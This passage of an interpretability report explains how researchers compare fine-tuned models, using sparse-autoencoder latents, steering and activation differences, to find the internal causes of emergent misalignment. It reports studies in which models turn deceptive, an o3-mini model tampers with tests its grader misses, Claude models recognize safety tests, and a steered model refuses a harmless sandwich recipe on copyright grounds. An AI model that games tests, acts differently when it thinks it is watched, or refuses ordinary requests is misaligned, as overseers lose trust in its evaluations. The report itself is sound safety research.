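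However, the dictionary can't reveal a feature it lacks. Suppose fine-tuning creates a new direction in each of two models. Both directions have a cosine of 0.5 with the encoder vector of the same old latent but are otherwise unrelated. The latent's input rises equally in both models, although the new directions have a cosine of only 0.25 with each other, so the researcher would see a match where the models mostly differ. If a new direction doesn't overlap with any encoder vector, it stays in the reconstruction error and no latent changes.

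The OpenAI researchers chose the base model's dictionary because they expected the important representations to form before fine-tuning. They note that longer or broader training may change a model too much for this approach to work.

Several of their checks use evidence from outside the dictionary. To test the latent's meaning, they had another model pick out jailbreak prompts that ask the assistant to adopt a transgressive character. The latent's peak activation separated these prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. To test its causal role, they subtracted its decoder vector from the misaligned models, which suppressed the misaligned answers. This result was not guaranteed, because they had selected the latent for its effect when added to the original model.

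They also steered the original GPT-4o with the latent and measured the training loss on each fine-tuning data set. The loss fell on every data set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every data set of correct advice. Training on bad advice therefore directly favors activating this latent, which helps explain why narrow training spreads to other behavior.

Some of the supporting evidence uses no latents. The paper describes concurrent work in which Soligo and colleagues subtracted a model's average activation on aligned answers from its average on misaligned ones. Adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from various misaligned models made them more aligned. The OpenAI researchers also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for incorrect answers. The model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in the reasoning it wrote before answering.

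The change in the toxic persona latent's strength perfectly separated the misaligned from the aligned models in the main comparison. Its strength had already risen when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although those models gave no misaligned answers on the main test. When the researchers ranked latents using the fine-tuning data without the 44 prompts, this latent came 58th out of 2.1 million, so someone who didn't know which behavior to look for could plausibly have found it.

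Another group, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), has since found similar features in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* used SAEs to compare four open-weight models before and after misalignment training. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models nearly to their original rate of misaligned answers. This supports the claim that the same kinds of features can be found repeatedly, but not that any particular decoder vector can be.

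The toxic persona does not explain every misaligned answer. When the OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on text and code written by people, some models gave misaligned answers even though the latent's activation hardly rose. These models were also often incoherent, and harmless data had nearly the same effect as bad data, so the researchers suspect a different cause. Two models can therefore score alike on a behavioral test for different internal reasons, which the researcher with the two cheaters has to rule out.

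The comparison also doesn't cover the cheaters' case, because every model analyzed with the dictionary was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned. In the version trained on reward hacks, they found a latent for characters deceiving each other. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model more likely to confidently answer questions that required tools it didn't have.

The study also examined an o3-mini model that had learned to tamper with tests during reinforcement learning because its grader missed the tampering. This model is much closer to one caught cheating, and it too became more deceptive. But the study compared only its behavior, so it is unknown whether it shares a latent with the GPT-4o version.

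### Evaluation awareness in Claude

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* applies a fixed dictionary to a production model. During training, the model had become more likely to point out that it was in a safety test. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model also recognized tests without saying so, and whether this recognition improved its behavior.

Anthropic trained an SAE on one snapshot of the model and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed about the same on other snapshots. It then compared an early snapshot with the final model. On scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, the latents whose activation rose most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text. For one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured the latents on the prompts alone, so the model's remarks about being tested can't explain the increase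 there.

To check this without a dictionary, Anthropic exaggerated the difference between the models' outputs. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The method, logit diff amplification, samples from

$$\text{logits}_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(\text{logits}_{\text{final}} - \text{logits}_{\text{earlier}})$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the final model, and higher values increase its differences from the earlier one. When Anthropic amplified the difference from Claude Sonnet 4, statements identifying the scenarios as tests appeared more often, and in many cases sooner. This supports the attribution premise because the change appears in the outputs as well as in the latents.

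Anthropic also computed directions from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activation for a prompt describing a real conversation from the activation for one describing a test. It steered against these directions and against ten related latents on 100 scenarios. The final model had never misbehaved on these scenarios, and it had called them tests more than 80% of the time. Steering against any of the directions reduced such remarks, and steering against some of them raised the rate of misaligned actions to as much as 8% or 9%. Steering against ten random latents, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones, reduced the remarks less and caused no misaligned actions.

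That is good evidence that the latents play a causal role under steering, but the evidence from unsteered behavior is weaker. Anthropic sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier snapshot of the model and checked whether four of the latents predicted which ones were misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the latents predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance, so they explain a small part of the variation in the model's unsteered behavior.

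The effect also depended on the test, as steering never produced misaligned actions in scenarios involving financial crime. Anthropic could not rule out that some directions combine test recognition with ethical behavior. It found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that changed, but did not treat this as conclusive. A fixed dictionary could lack a latent for such a change.

Anthropic repeated the steering tests on Claude Opus 4.5, after removing training material that it suspected of encouraging evaluation awareness. In automated audits, steering with random latents also increased misbehavior, though less than steering with the chosen directions, so part of the increase probably came from the disturbance itself. On tests of deception and sycophancy, random latents sometimes changed the scores as much as the chosen directions did. The causal evidence is therefore weaker for Opus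 4.5 than for Sonnet 4.5.

Later system cards also report evaluation awareness. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, with modest effects on behavior so far. Anthropic reports that evaluation awareness is significant in Claude Mythos 5 and that the model doesn't always express it. These similar descriptions don't show that the models recognize tests in the same way.

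### Steering across Llama and Qwen

A fixed dictionary doesn't work for models from different families, so Jiralerspong and Bricken relied on the Llama-to-Qwen steering test described earlier, which uses directions found without the crosscoder. Besides the direction for sycophancy, they translated two others, for evil and hallucinating behavior. For each direction $v^A$, they took the shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to it and averaged the same latents' Qwen vectors:

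$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i c_i}, \qquad c_i = \cos(v^A, d_i^A)$$

None of the three directions was close to any single latent. The highest cosine similarity with any of the 131,072 Llama decoder vectors was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. These values are still far above roughly 0.07, the highest expected from that many random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions. The dictionary therefore represented each behavior partly, through several latents.

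The sycophancy transfer worked, which supports the "shared" label for the latents involved. A pair of unrelated decoder vectors would be unlikely to produce the right behavior.

But the test covers a group of latents, and some could be mismatched without changing the average much. It also doesn't show that Qwen uses this direction when it is sycophantic without steering. A stronger test would compute a sycophancy direction from Qwen's own responses and measure its cosine similarity with the translated direction.

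The exclusive latents also passed behavioral tests. Jiralerspong and Bricken steered both models with the broad Chinese Communist Party latent and the American exceptionalism latent, using 30 prompts for each, and had Claude rate the answers. Adding the Party latent made Qwen's answers more aligned with the Party and subtracting it made them less so, while Llama's answers hardly changed. The American exceptionalism latent had an effect only in Llama and only when added. When the prompts concerned other countries, the steered models still brought up China or America, so the latents don't represent propaganda or national pride in general.

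A second crosscoder, trained on GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, also found a Party latent, this time in the DeepSeek model. This is useful evidence that the result is repeatable, because both the dictionary and the comparison model were new. It is weaker evidence of how widely models share the feature, because DeepSeek built this model on Qwen3-8B.

The same crosscoder found the copyright latent in GPT-OSS. Adding it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Subtracting it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the protected work. The latent therefore controls the refusal, not the model's memory of the text. Anyone can check the difference in behavior without the dictionary by asking both models for copyrighted text and seeing which one refuses.

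Other latents had clear descriptions but no consistent effect. For example, steering with a Qwen latent for the Falun Gong movement did not reliably change the answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that such latents accompany the behavior but have little influence on it.

### Traces that researchers can read without a dictionary

When a dictionary finds a difference between a model organism and its original, the difference may be real but peculiar to model organisms. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the Activation Difference Lens, which looks for such differences without training anything. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after narrow fine-tuning and averaged the difference between the activations at each of the first five tokens:

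$$\bar{\delta}_j = \overline{h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}}$$

They then converted each average difference into related words and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. The differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered that model with the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

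The tests covered 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A GPT-5 agent that had the Lens results and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. With 50 questions but no Lens results, it succeeded in 39%.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no such trace. The researchers suspect that narrow fine-tuning overfits. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing cakes a little, whatever the text. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in two models, as overfitting would predict, but the result for the third was unclear.

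Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten fine-tuning samples made a large difference. When there were equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer identify the subject reliably. However, the models also learned the intended false beliefs less well, especially the smallest Llama.

The Lens confirms that the differences in these organisms exist in the models and were not created by dictionary training. But the organisms may be unusually easy cases. Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on the same four kinds of organism, so its ten successes probably overstate how often it would find a difference that arose in broader training.

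If the trained cheater's training data consisted only of tampered tests, the model may always represent something about tests, even when reading a recipe. A dictionary could learn a latent for this trace, and the researcher could mistake that latent for the cause of the cheating. If the found cheater lacked the latent, the two models would then appear to cheat through different mechanisms. The researcher can check by measuring the latent's activation on unrelated text, or by retraining the cheater with ordinary examples mixed in. Fine-tuning a second model on honest solutions to the same coding tasks would show how much of the trace comes from the subject alone.

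### Why successful steering is not enough

Most of these studies rely on steering to show that a latent matters. Steering shows that the later layers respond to a direction, but a model may normally produce the same behavior in another way. For example, adding the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o malicious, but the models fine-tuned on human-written data gave misaligned answers with hardly any change in that latent.

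Suppose two orthogonal directions, $a$ and $b$, both promote tampering, and a model tampers when their strengths add up to more than 1. The trained cheater uses $a$ and the found cheater uses $b$. Adding 2 units of $a$ would make an honest version of either model tamper. Subtracting 2 units of $a$ would stop both cheaters, as the table shows, even though the found cheater doesn't use $a$.

| | Trained cheater | Found cheater |
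|---|---|---|
| Normal strengths | $a = 2$, $b = 0$: tampers | $a = 0$, $b = 2$: tampers |
| Subtract 2 units of $a$ | $a = 0$, $b = 0$: stops | $a = -2$, $b = 2$: stops |
| Set $a$ to 0 | $a = 0$, $b = 0$: stops | $a = 0$, $b = 2$: still tampers |

Steering in both directions can therefore succeed in two models that cheat for different reasons. Setting the feature's strength to zero distinguishes the two models because it removes only activity that is already present.

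For cheaters with the same base model, the researcher can adapt the replacement that Minder and colleagues used in their study of narrow fine-tuning. Let $d$ be the matched latent's decoder vector. At each token of the same transcript, the researcher changes the cheater's activation $h$ to

$$\tilde{h} = h + \frac{d\,d^\top}{\|d\|^2}\,(h^{\text{base}} - h)$$

This replaces only the component along $d$ with the base model's value. If tampering falls sharply in both cheaters, and falls much less when the researcher uses other latents' decoder vectors, fine-tuning's change along $d$ helps cause the cheating in both. If tampering falls only in the trained cheater, the found cheater probably relies on something else or has a backup mechanism. As with the sleeper agent, the behavior may depend on several latents, so the researcher should also replace groups of related latents before deciding that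 the mechanisms differ.
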